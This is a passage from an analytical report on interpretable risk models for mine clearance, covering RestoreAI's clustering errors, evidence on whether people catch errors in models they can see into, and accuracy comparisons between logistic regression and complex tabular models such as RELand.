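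New finds may correct the error. The risk just west of the post stays near 80 percent, so the team would soon find any mine there, and that find would turn the line back towards the row. Without one, the line stays where it is.

### Whether readable steps make a readable chain

Combining simple models can make them much harder to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied models that vote on a yes-or-no answer. They asked, among other things, whether a given set of features is enough to settle the answer, whatever values the others take. For a single weighted sum, this is easy to check by setting each remaining feature to its least favourable value. With two weighted sums, the least favourable value for one may be the most favourable for the other, so checking features one at a time no longer works. Bassan and colleagues proved that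 this check becomes intractable with only two linear models, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

RestoreAI also combines several simple models, one for each line, but this difficulty largely does not apply to it because the proof concerns models with many features, and a tile has only two coordinates. A program can draw the total risk for the whole field and show how much each line contributes to the risk of any tile.

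Tracing a bad result to its cause is harder. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) examined a system that captioned photographs in three steps: detecting objects and activities, composing sentences and choosing the best one. They paid people to correct the output of each step, which improved the final captions by 18, 3 and 27 percent respectively. The designers had expected the first step to matter more than the last.

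Some corrections made the result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first step wrongly listed a computer. After people removed the computer, the second step treated a bear with glasses as unlikely and described a person instead.

RestoreAI's steps depend on each other in a similar way. The straight version's regression weights come from lines through clusters with a 100-metre radius. If a deminer corrects the grouping in the example by reducing the radius to 75 metres, the weights still come from the old clusters. The correction fixes the L-shaped cluster but may make risk estimates elsewhere less accurate. Researchers could measure this by having deminers correct the clusters during a replay in the RestoreAI simulator and comparing the scores.

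A final percentage also doesn't show which step the uncertainty came from. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), a paper on software for tracking particles in physics experiments, separates the uncertainty that each step adds from the uncertainty passed on by the previous step. In the minefield example, RestoreAI would print either 10 or 56 percent for the western tile, depending on the grouping, while a deminer who considers the two groupings equally likely should put it at about 33 percent.

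Testing the clusters afterwards can give false reassurance. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) applied clustering to blood cells of a single type, which should not form distinct groups. An ordinary test still found a highly significant difference between the clusters on all six genes examined, because the algorithm had grouped the cells to make the clusters differ. A test that accounted for this found a difference on only two. Similarly, a large distance between two clusters of mines does not prove that they are separate rows if the program used distance to separate them.

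One remedy is to show how uncertain the grouping is. *Clustering trajectories of modelled estimates* (2026), a study of heart disease across countries, recommends reporting how likely each country is to belong to each cluster and leaving the ambiguous ones unclassified. A demining map could likewise show the lines for both groupings and let the team decide.

### Where a deminer could intervene

A deminer who sees the L-shaped cluster has several ways to act, and some affect much more of the map than others.

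| Change | Effect on later steps | Support in the published system |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a find, for instance one that a flood moved | The cluster may split, its line moves, and risks change across the field | None, except by editing the input data |
| Split a cluster | Two lines replace one, and each tile gets a combined risk from both | None |
| Redraw a line | Both distances change for every tile, but the clusters and weights stay the same | None |
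| Change the radius | Any cluster in the field may change, while the regression keeps its old weights | A setting that the researchers fix before the search |
| Ignore the ranking and clear another tile | Other risks change only if the tile contains a mine | The virtual deminer never does this |

RestoreAI has no interface for operators yet, so these are mostly options for a future version. It formally uses human judgement only through the expert estimates in the Bayesian version. Experts supply these before training, when they know nothing about the particular row in front of the team.

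Splitting the cluster is the best correction in the example because it does not change the other clusters. A future version would have to store the split, or the next recalculation would join the rows again. Removing a find is riskier because someone could also delete the mine from the clearance record by mistake. The program should keep the removed find on the map but leave it out of the line.

A deminer can ignore the ranking without any software, but the bad line would stay in place, so they would have to keep overriding the same error tile after tile.

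### Evidence that the program never uses

Searched ground with no mines is strong evidence about where a row ends. Suppose a deminer thinks a row is equally likely to stop at the last mine found or to continue, and expects half the tiles on a continuing row to contain a mine. After four consecutive empty tiles, the chance that the row continues falls from 50 to about 6 percent. RestoreAI would give the fifth tile the same risk as before, because it calculates its lines only from the mines found. In the L-shaped example, the team could search a long stretch of the false line without lowering the risk RestoreAI gives the next tile.

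The program also ignores the spacing of the mines. Lake, Sadler and Casey (1997), in *Detecting regularity in minefields using collinearity and a modified Euclidean algorithm*, looked for evenly spaced points in a line, and could discard a line if its spacing didn't fit what people knew about the minefield. Walsh and Raftery (2002), in *Detecting Mines in Minefields With Linear Characteristics*, assumed roughly parallel rows when deciding which objects in an aerial image were mines. Both methods sort objects that a sensor has already detected, whereas RestoreAI estimates the risk of mines that nobody has detected. Its creators may therefore be right to call it the first AI system to predict risk from patterns, although these earlier methods already used patterns to identify mines.

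The records behind RestoreAI also list each mine's type, model and depth, which the program leaves out. If the two rows in the example contained different types of mine, that alone would be a good reason to keep the rows separate.

### Searching later and not searching at all

RestoreAI states in its abstract that its best version needs 24 percent less time to find all the mines. In the simulation, the straight version found the last mine after 902 tiles, compared with 1,194 for the row-by-row search. A real team using the straight version would not know that it had found the last mine, so it would have to clear the other 358 tiles too, and both searches would take equally long. The team would still remove most of the mines earlier, which is valuable if people are already using the land or if the money may run out.

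If officials use the map to decide which tiles to leave unsearched, a falsely low risk estimate can kill someone. For example, the Bayesian version was the fastest to find half of the mines, but it ranked one mine's tile so low that it didn't find that mine until 94 percent of the field was clear.

The experiment did not test how well RestoreAI estimates the risk that remains before land release, although the researchers claim that it improves this estimate. A test would have required stopping the search at various points and comparing the number of mines the program predicted in the remaining tiles with the actual number.

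The design gives good reason for doubt because a tile far from all the lines gets a risk close to zero even if it lies on an undiscovered row. *Identifying minefields and verifying clearance* points out more generally that searching the most likely places does not provide confidence that no unknown minefield remains.

*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) used records from Granada, a Colombian municipality where about 10 percent of the areas were contaminated. Simulated teams sent to the 10 percent of areas with the highest predicted risk reached only 39 percent of the contaminated areas, even with the best model. Allowing field checks on another 10 percent of the areas before assigning the teams raised this to 70 percent.

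Checks were most useful in areas near the cut-off for sending a team, because they were most likely to change the decision there. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues also derived a rule for the cut-off. If a check costs one fifth as much as sending a team and the budget is large enough, teams should go straight to areas with a risk above 80 percent, and areas just below that should be checked first. The rule needs calibrated risks, but when RestoreAI's straight version predicts a risk of 80 percent, the actual risk is only about 12 percent.

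Deminers release land without clearing all of it. *Applying "All Reasonable Effort" in the Falkland Islands Mine Clearance Programme* (Hewitson and Marot, 2021) describes a core aim of the programme, which ran from 2009 to 2020, as sending technical teams only to land that justified it. Sri Lanka's standard (SLNMAC, 2024) requires "all reasonable effort" until there is justifiable confidence that an area contains no explosives. The international definition of clearance, given in the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), is stricter and requires the removal or destruction of all explosive ordnance in a specified area, normally to a specified depth.

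Statistics can support such decisions if they are based on data from searched ground. McKinstry, Pulsipher and Gilbert (2003) described tools for calculating how many strips a team must survey to reach a chosen level of confidence that it has missed no mines, allowing for detector errors. A simpler calculation shows the limits of sampling. If the team wanted to release the remaining 358 tiles after searching some of them at random, and ten contained mines, it would have to search 92 tiles for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, but 341 for the same chance if only one tile were mined.

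Overrides to search a tile and overrides to skip one therefore need different rules. Searching a tile because a deminer distrusts its low risk rating takes about ten deminer-days, so it makes sense to let any deminer do this. Skipping a tile should require survey evidence and a named person who takes responsibility. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Mine Action Frameworks* warns that where legal responsibility is unclear, people hurt on released land may have little chance of compensation. The people who will farm the land also need to hear the reasons. AIhub's *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance* (2024) reports that demining organisations in the Colombian work on RELand asked for an interpretable model because they have to explain to communities why they clear some areas before others.

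## Whether people catch the errors of a model they can see into

Kischelewski and colleagues expect deminers to overrule RestoreAI because they can see how it works, but no deminer has yet had the chance. In the best controlled evidence on whether seeing into a model helps people correct it, volunteers priced apartments, and those who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. In the best evidence from real work, child-protection hotline workers often made good decisions despite a wrong score, without seeing any weights.

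### Pricing apartments with an open or a closed model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which adds up weighted features to give a price. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not fit them to the results.

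In the first experiment, all participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. For four groups, the researchers varied only how they presented the model. Two groups saw a regression with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and two saw one with all eight. In each pair, one group could see the weights and the other could not. After rounding, both regressions gave the same price for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation. A fifth group worked without a model.

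Each participant practised on 10 apartments, learning the real price each time, and then priced 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

The open model with two features was the easiest to predict. The test statistics imply that people's guesses about it were closer by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. But people did not follow this model more closely than the closed model with eight features. Following it more closely would have helped with ordinary apartments, because participants' own adjustments made those estimates worse on average. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of 50,000 dollars, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

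The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, was meant to test whether participants would catch a model's error. The regression added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Participants with any version of the model gave higher prices than those without one, and those who could see the weights stayed closest to the inflated prediction.

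All four experiments included this apartment. The table shows how much closer people with an open model stayed to the wrong price than people with a closed one. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Difference |
|---|---|
| 1: original version | 0.19 |
| 2: all prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3: participants priced every apartment before they met the model | 0.01 |
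| 4: no guessing of the model's prediction, no warning | 0.37 |
| 4: no guessing, with a warning about the unusual layout | 0.00 |

A difference of 0.37 means that about 64 percent of the people with a closed model moved further from the wrong price than the average person with an open one. If seeing into the model had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The harm is modest, but people who argue for open models usually expect a benefit.

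The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people departed from its prediction for this apartment, but people who saw the weights made estimates further from the actual sale price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one.

### Why the weights got in the way

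Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have given people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, meaning that they stayed close to that number afterward. Those who could see the weights guessed the inflated prediction more accurately, so they started from a higher number. Those who couldn't see them often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower one.

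In the third experiment, people priced all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, and seeing the model's weights no longer did harm. They had already looked at each layout, and the number in front of them was their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but the harm recurred, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. These participants corrected more of the error, and among them the disadvantage of the open model disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment.

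For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message reduced the difference between open and closed models from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, but that could easily be chance. The overload explanation is also weakened because the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes, even though eight visible weights are much more to read than two. Another possibility, which the researchers raised before the first experiment, is that people follow a model more readily once they understand how it reached its answer.

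Whatever the cause, a warning about unusual inputs helped, and a demining program could give one without showing any weights. RestoreAI already has the numbers to warn a team that a line goes through only two finds or misses one of its own finds by 40 metres.

Visible weights did help the researchers find an error. They noticed the regression's large weight on bathrooms and used it to design the trap. An auditor with time to look for such weaknesses is much better placed to find them than somebody who has to price the next apartment, so a model's transparency may be most useful before anybody relies on the model.

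It is hard to know how far these results apply to deminers. The participants were laypeople who earned a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50. An experienced deminer knows what a minefield looks like and has strong reasons to pay attention. A line drawn over a map of finds also shows a bad fit more directly than a column of weights does. The experiments are still good evidence against assuming that people catch a model's errors more easily when they can see into it.

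### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a statistical score to help screen calls about child abuse and neglect. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes a logistic regression with more than 100 factors drawn from public records. The model estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years if the county investigates, and how likely another call about the child is if it does not. The screener sees a single number from 1 to 20, which is the highest score for any child in the call. A foster-care score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor can override it.

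This is the same type of model that RestoreAI uses, but the screeners could not see the weights or the values that the program had put into the formula. They did have the caller's account and access to the county's records.

For more than two years, a fault in the system gave some families the wrong score. Some database queries returned zero instead of the real value, so the program could miss part of a family's history. Researchers later recalculated the scores and could compare those the screeners had seen with the correct ones, an experiment nobody could ethically have set up on purpose.

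*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 calls in which staff could choose whether to send an investigator. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent one in almost 60 percent of the cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30 percent of the others. The investigators, who could not see the score, mostly confirmed these decisions. More than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

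The pattern was less obvious for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake.

### Good decisions without spotting the fault

The screeners may not have recognised the wrong scores. In a later, more careful analysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compared cases with the same correct score and accounted for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. The odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct.

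That ratio is higher than perfect correction would produce. Screeners who caught every error would have treated the two kinds of case alike, and the ratio would be 1. The fault probably affected cases that were riskier in ways that even the correct score did not capture, and the odds that these investigations led to services or reopened an earlier case were 2.8 times as high. The screeners were responding to real danger, but they may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the score.

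The later analysis also found weak evidence of over-reliance. In 41 cases, the screen wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory. The odds that staff investigated were 2.4 times as high as in comparable cases without the mark, and the investigations less often led to services. With so few cases, the increase did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but it is plausible because screeners had to ask a supervisor for permission to disagree with the mark.

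Experience made little difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suspected that the screeners coped well because many had learned the job before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested this with 76 screeners, of whom 11 were long-serving, 16 had joined after the score was introduced and 49 were temporary. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for the long-serving screeners and 1.1 for the newer ones, so the newer staff relied on it slightly more.

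When a score was too low, however, all three groups adjusted by nearly the same amount. For calls without a mandatory mark, they were 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the same displayed score was correct. The study could not measure whether one group made better decisions, and supervisors may have given the harder cases to experienced staff. Still, the results do not support the idea that only people who have worked without a model can resist its errors.

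The results also do not depend on knowledge of the formula. In a county survey, 94 percent of the screeners said that they understood what the score predicted and how to use it, but none of them could have calculated a score. They could draw on what a caller described, such as an injury or a missing parent, and on the records, which still showed the history that the program had read as zero.

An open model's weights alone would not have shown the screeners this fault, because the weights were correct. A list of the input values might have, if a screener had noticed a zero for a family with a long case file. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners might also have trusted such a list and stopped reading the original records. A deminer's equivalent of the list is the map of finds, where a missing or misplaced find should be easy to spot, provided the team also keeps its own record.

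### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies examine past decisions, whereas *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in a large Colorado county. The model was a logistic regression fitted with LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. It had several hundred candidate features, mostly about a household's past contact with child protection, and an AUC of 0.76. Teams of about five social workers saw a score from 1 to 20 for one randomly chosen group of families and no score for the rest. They knew what kinds of data went into the score but received no explanation of why a particular score was high.

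The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated different families, not more families overall, and they did not simply choose those with the highest scores. The researchers' evidence suggests that the teams made better choices.

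The division of labour between the score and the team may explain this. The score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with a score talked more about what had changed in the family. Teams without one may have spent more of their effort looking up the family's history.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with scores did better than the model would have done alone. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial's results, because the law did not allow the researchers to let the model decide. The trial supports giving professionals a simple model and the freedom to disagree with it. It does not show whether visible weights would have added any benefit, because the researchers did not test an open version of the score.

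### Relying too much and adjusting too much

Other evidence on how people use scores is less encouraging. People sometimes follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a danger that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, in which they act on a false alarm. A deminer who treats a low-risk tile as safe makes an error of omission. De-Arteaga and colleagues give pilots in highly automated cockpits as a well-known example and cite research that links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure.

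Whether people catch an error can also depend on its direction. In Maryland, staff mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations for some offenders. According to research that Fogliato and colleagues review, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly high.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it, and whether borrowers would default. A risk score made the predictions more accurate in almost every version of the test. But across six ways of presenting the score, participants could not reliably judge how good it was, or how good their own predictions were. In all but one case, they relied on the score as much where it performed badly as where it performed well. It also raised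 their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen worry that it is circular for organisations to bring in a model to improve people's judgement and then ask the same people to catch its mistakes.

Explanations don't necessarily help people catch a model's errors. In a study of Facebook's News Feed that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, being able to predict the model's output did not mean that participants could correct its mistakes.

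People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful model. In work summarised by Cheng and Chouldechova, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make errors. People relied on it more if they could alter its predictions, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people knowingly gave up some accuracy for this control.

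This is a good reason to let deminers adjust a risk map, because an unused map saves no time, but it is little evidence that their adjustments would be right. Fogliato and colleagues review studies of pricing and stock control in which overrides lowered overall performance. Store managers did better when they knew something that the program ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop. A demining program should therefore store the original risk alongside the adjusted one, so that someone can later check which was more accurate.

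### What a good override needs

A good override usually starts with a fact that the model lacks. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, as the 2021 version of the apartment paper explains. A model may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. On the hotline, such a fact might come from the caller, and in a minefield, from a villager or from ground the team has already searched. Without such a fact, an operator who overrides a model that is usually right will probably make the result worse.

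It also helps to collect such facts before looking at the output. The Allegheny screeners entered the details of a call before they received a score, much as participants in the third apartment experiment priced every apartment before they saw the model. The evidence for making this a rule is mixed, according to Fogliato and colleagues, but a demining team could easily try it by marking the areas it suspects on a map that shows only the finds before opening the risk map.

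Operators also need time to catch errors. A typical referral in Allegheny County took 30 to 60 minutes to process. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that a screening team in Colorado spent five to ten minutes on each case and decided after only one or two minutes of discussion. Deminers have more time, since a team of ten needs about a day for one tile and can spend half an hour discussing which tile should be next. A forecaster watching a storm approach a burned valley can't spend that long, so they have to do most of the thinking about when to depart from the threshold before the rain.

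People's authority to overrule the model also matters, and small rules can change it. In the first year of the Allegheny score, staff investigated only 63 percent of the cases marked mandatory, so they clearly felt free to disagree. The county documented and reviewed these overrides. But the 41 cases marked by mistake suggest that having to ask permission pushes people towards the model. This is another reason to require approval only for leaving a tile unsearched, where a push towards caution does the least harm.

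Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Organisations that use high-risk systems must also make sure that the overseers are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. It is less certain that the Act covers logistic regression. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list it among the established methods that can fall outside the definition of an AI system because they do not go beyond basic data processing. But the guidelines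 are not binding, and they also treat supervised learning, which includes fitting a logistic regression to past cases, as a typical AI technique.

Finally, people can learn to override a model well only if they find out how their earlier overrides turned out. In the apartment experiments, participants learned the real price of each practice apartment, but none had a strange layout, so participants got no practice in catching the model's errors on strange layouts. Hotline screeners get feedback mainly on the families they choose for an investigator to visit, because a family they pass over may never come up again.

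Mine clearance can do better if the team eventually searches every tile, because it will then learn what was in both the tile a deminer chose and the program's first choice. But mines are rare. Suppose the program's choices hold a mine 5 percent of the time and the deminers' choices 10 percent. A team would need about 430 overrides to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this twofold difference. At one override a week, that would take more than eight years, so organisations would have to pool records from many teams and note the reason for each override. If a deminer persuades officials to leave a tile unsearched, the team may get no feedback until somebody steps on a mine.

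## How much predictive power the simple model gives up

An organisation that gives its deminers a readable model may lose accuracy, which in a minefield means more wasted searches or more missed mines. Complex models now take all the top places on benchmark tables, although the rankings don't show how much worse a linear model would do. In a Colombian comparison of models that predict where mines are, logistic regression did considerably worse than more complex models, but more of the gap came from how the researchers trained the models than from the type of model.

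### The case against a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is about data in tables, with features that mean something to people in the field, after somebody has cleaned and prepared them. On such data, logistic regression and short lists of rules often perform about as well as neural networks or boosted trees. (Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.)

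Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s, free-text repair tickets and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by interpreting the results and going back to the data, where they found errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

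This is good evidence that readable models help people improve their data, but weaker evidence that the readable model will still be the best one afterwards, because a boosted tree can also use any better features people discover.

A simple model can also be less exposed to data-entry errors because it needs fewer inputs, an advantage that accuracy tests usually miss. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict equally well. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with 2 percent of forms with two entries.

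### Why noisy outcomes leave room for simple models

The Rashomon effect, which makes coefficients hard to interpret, also makes it more likely that one of the many almost equally accurate models is simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turned this idea into something researchers could measure. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose error on the data is close to the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves:

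error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ

If the tolerance θ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is at most one percentage point above the best. A large set may well include models that use few features, or models in which risk only falls as distance increases.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that these sets are often large because many outcomes are partly random. Suppose one model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and another in 15 percent. If chance reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, the error rates rise to 26 and 29 percent, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. On a test of 500 cases, the margin of error for the better model also grows from 2.6 to 3.8 points, which makes the smaller gap harder to measure.

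Semenova and colleagues proved that noise of this kind increases the variance of a model's errors, and that a bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with that variance. An analyst who tests on held-out data will notice the gap and switch to a simpler type of model. As the researchers added noise to four data sets, the decision trees selected by cross-validation became shallower. In simpler types of model, a larger share of the possible models also performs nearly as well as the best one. The researchers showed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The analyst then has a better chance of finding an even simpler model that is still accurate.

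According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument requires enough noise and a simple type of model that can approximate the complex one well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that cases with very few good models are easy to construct, although most real tabular datasets seem to have many. Minefields may be less noisy than human behaviour. If soldiers laid a row of mines at exact intervals, a model that used the spacing could pick out individual tiles, while a weighted sum of two distances could only mark the whole strip.

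Choosing the tolerance also requires care when the outcome is rare. In Antioquia, a model that classified every cell as clean would have an error rate of only 1.6 percent. With θ at 0.02, it would belong to the Rashomon set even if the best model made no errors. A large set of "equally accurate" models should therefore reassure a deminer only if the error measure counts missed mines separately.

### What the benchmarks say about complex models

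For some years, the best-known evidence for simple models in medicine was a 2019 review of 71 studies by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues. They found that machine learning was on average no better than logistic regression in comparisons with a low risk of bias. This was a fair conclusion about the methods of the time, but the strongest alternatives to logistic regression have changed since then.

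The newest models are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, such a model uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the others, without a separate fitting step. The first version of TabPFN, the best-known series, could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features. The version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) can handle a million rows and 6,000 features, and has 220 million parameters.

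*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public ranking that developers can keep adding to. It compared 16 models on 51 data sets, chosen by hand from 1,053, with linear and logistic regression as one of two simple baselines. Boosted trees and neural networks competed for the lead overall, while foundation models were strongest on small tables. Prior Labs reported that by September 2026 the top ten were all foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models. The best version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the strongest model outside the foundation family, a neural network, on 96 percent of the test splits. In November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reported that a rival family of models, which anyone can download, ranked first on eight benchmarks.

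These results weaken a traditional argument for logistic regression, that complex models need more data than a field organisation has. Foundation models do particularly well on small tables and need little or no tuning.

The rankings are still a limited guide to a deminer's choice, for two reasons. First, TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, which count a win the same whether the margin is large or tiny. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 percent. By the same formula, TabPFN-3.5, which leads its rival TabFM by 84 points, should beat it about 62 percent of the time, but the lead doesn't measure how many fewer errors it would make. Second, Erickson and colleagues tested every model on the data as they stood, and they point out that better features could improve the results and change the order. TabArena therefore doesn't test Rudin's central claim, which is about models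 after repeated rounds of improving the data.

TabArena also leaves out tasks that require a model to work in a new place, as is usual in mine clearance. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets that includes such tasks. Some of its tests hold out whole groups, such as a country or a hospital, so that a model cannot learn from other cases in the same place. Foundation models did best on small tables with random splits, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on held-out groups. TabPFN-3.5 has since matched the best of them on held-out groups in tables of up to 100,000 rows. A deminer could not follow any of these leading models, so the difficulty of predicting in new places is not in itself an argument for logistic regression.

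### Predicting mines in a new municipality

The most relevant comparison comes from the work on RELand, a Colombian system that estimates risk in 500-metre square cells. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used records from 15 municipalities in Antioquia. They trained each model on 14 municipalities and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until they had tested on all 15.

The paper also measures how many clean cells a model ranks above a mined one, on average. A team searching the riskiest cells first would work through this many false alarms, on average, before reaching a given mined cell. The paper describes the number as the false alarms before a region is fully clear, but the formula averages over the mined cells, so the team would work through more false alarms before reaching the last one.

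In a municipality with *N* clean cells, the number of false alarms is *N* × (1 − AUC), ignoring ties. With 2,000 clean cells, each 0.01 drop in AUC adds 20 falsely flagged cells, or 5 square kilometres. The table gives averages over the 15 municipalities, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | AUC | Clean cells ranked above a mined one |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, distance to the nearest past event only | 0.864 (0.115) | 227 (211) |
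| Logistic regression, all features | 0.865 (0.141) | 258 (243) |
| Logistic regression, all features, trained to rank | 0.875 (0.139) | 219 (250) |
| Boosted trees, all features | 0.889 (0.092) | 207 (207) |
| Neural network, all features | 0.893 (0.118) | 198 (243) |
| RELand | 0.929 (0.044) | 132 (134) |
| Black-box version of RELand | 0.942 (0.034) | 107 (105) |

RELand produces about 125 fewer false alarms for each mined cell than logistic regression on all features, which amounts to 31 square kilometres of ground. The black-box version produces another 25 fewer. RELand is also a neural network, so this second difference doesn't measure the predictive power lost by choosing a model that people can follow. A deminer who wanted a readable calculation would have to use logistic regression and accept about 150 more false alarms for each mined cell than with the black box.

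However, less than half of that gap came from changing the type of model. Replacing logistic regression with an ordinary neural network removed 60 false alarms, and changing how the network was trained removed another 91.

The new training method, invariant risk minimisation, first divides the cells into easy and hard ones. Easy cells follow the rule that mines lie near past events and nowhere else. Hard cells either contain a mine far from any past event or contain no mine despite a past event nearby. The method penalises a model that does well on one kind at the expense of the other, which pushes the model to use features such as terrain and land use where past events are misleading.

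The comparison did not include a logistic regression trained in this way, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement an interpretable model could have achieved. A different training method offers indirect evidence. When Dulce Rubio and colleagues added a penalty for ranking clean cells above mined ones, logistic regression's false alarms fell from 258 to 219. The neural network with the same penalty had 208, so the gap between the two models shrank from 60 to 11.

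RELand's average AUC is 0.064 higher than that of logistic regression on all features, but the size of the gain is uncertain because AUC varies widely across municipalities. Some municipalities are hard for every model, so we would need the difference in each one to judge whether the gain could be luck. From the separate spreads, we can only tell that the gain is between 1.3 and 2.6 standard errors, and the usual threshold for statistical significance with 15 municipalities is about 2.1. RELand's much smaller spread is arguably as valuable as its higher average, since an organisation works in particular municipalities and can't offset poor results there with good results elsewhere.

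### Where the one-feature model goes blind

Distance to the nearest recorded mine accident or discovery predicts the location of other mines surprisingly well on its own. People who lay mines to protect a place usually lay several, so one mine is strong evidence of others nearby.

But the model can only rank cells by their distance from the nearest recorded event. A mined cell 12 kilometres from one would get a lower risk than every clean cell that is closer, whatever weight the regression puts on distance. The events come from civilian and military reports, so a mined path that nobody used, or whose accidents nobody reported, looks as safe as ground where there was never any fighting. The model also marks a hotspot around every past event, including those where no mines remain.

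Adding the other features to logistic regression raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when fewer of the highest-risk cells are false alarms, from 0.17 to 0.25. The AUC also rose slightly, but the average number of false alarms increased from 227 to 258. The AUC and the number of false alarms can rise together because the average AUC gives every municipality the same weight, while the count of false alarms depends more on the large ones. In El Carmen de Viboral, one of the 15 municipalities, the map from the full regression marked wide areas around the true locations as dangerous.

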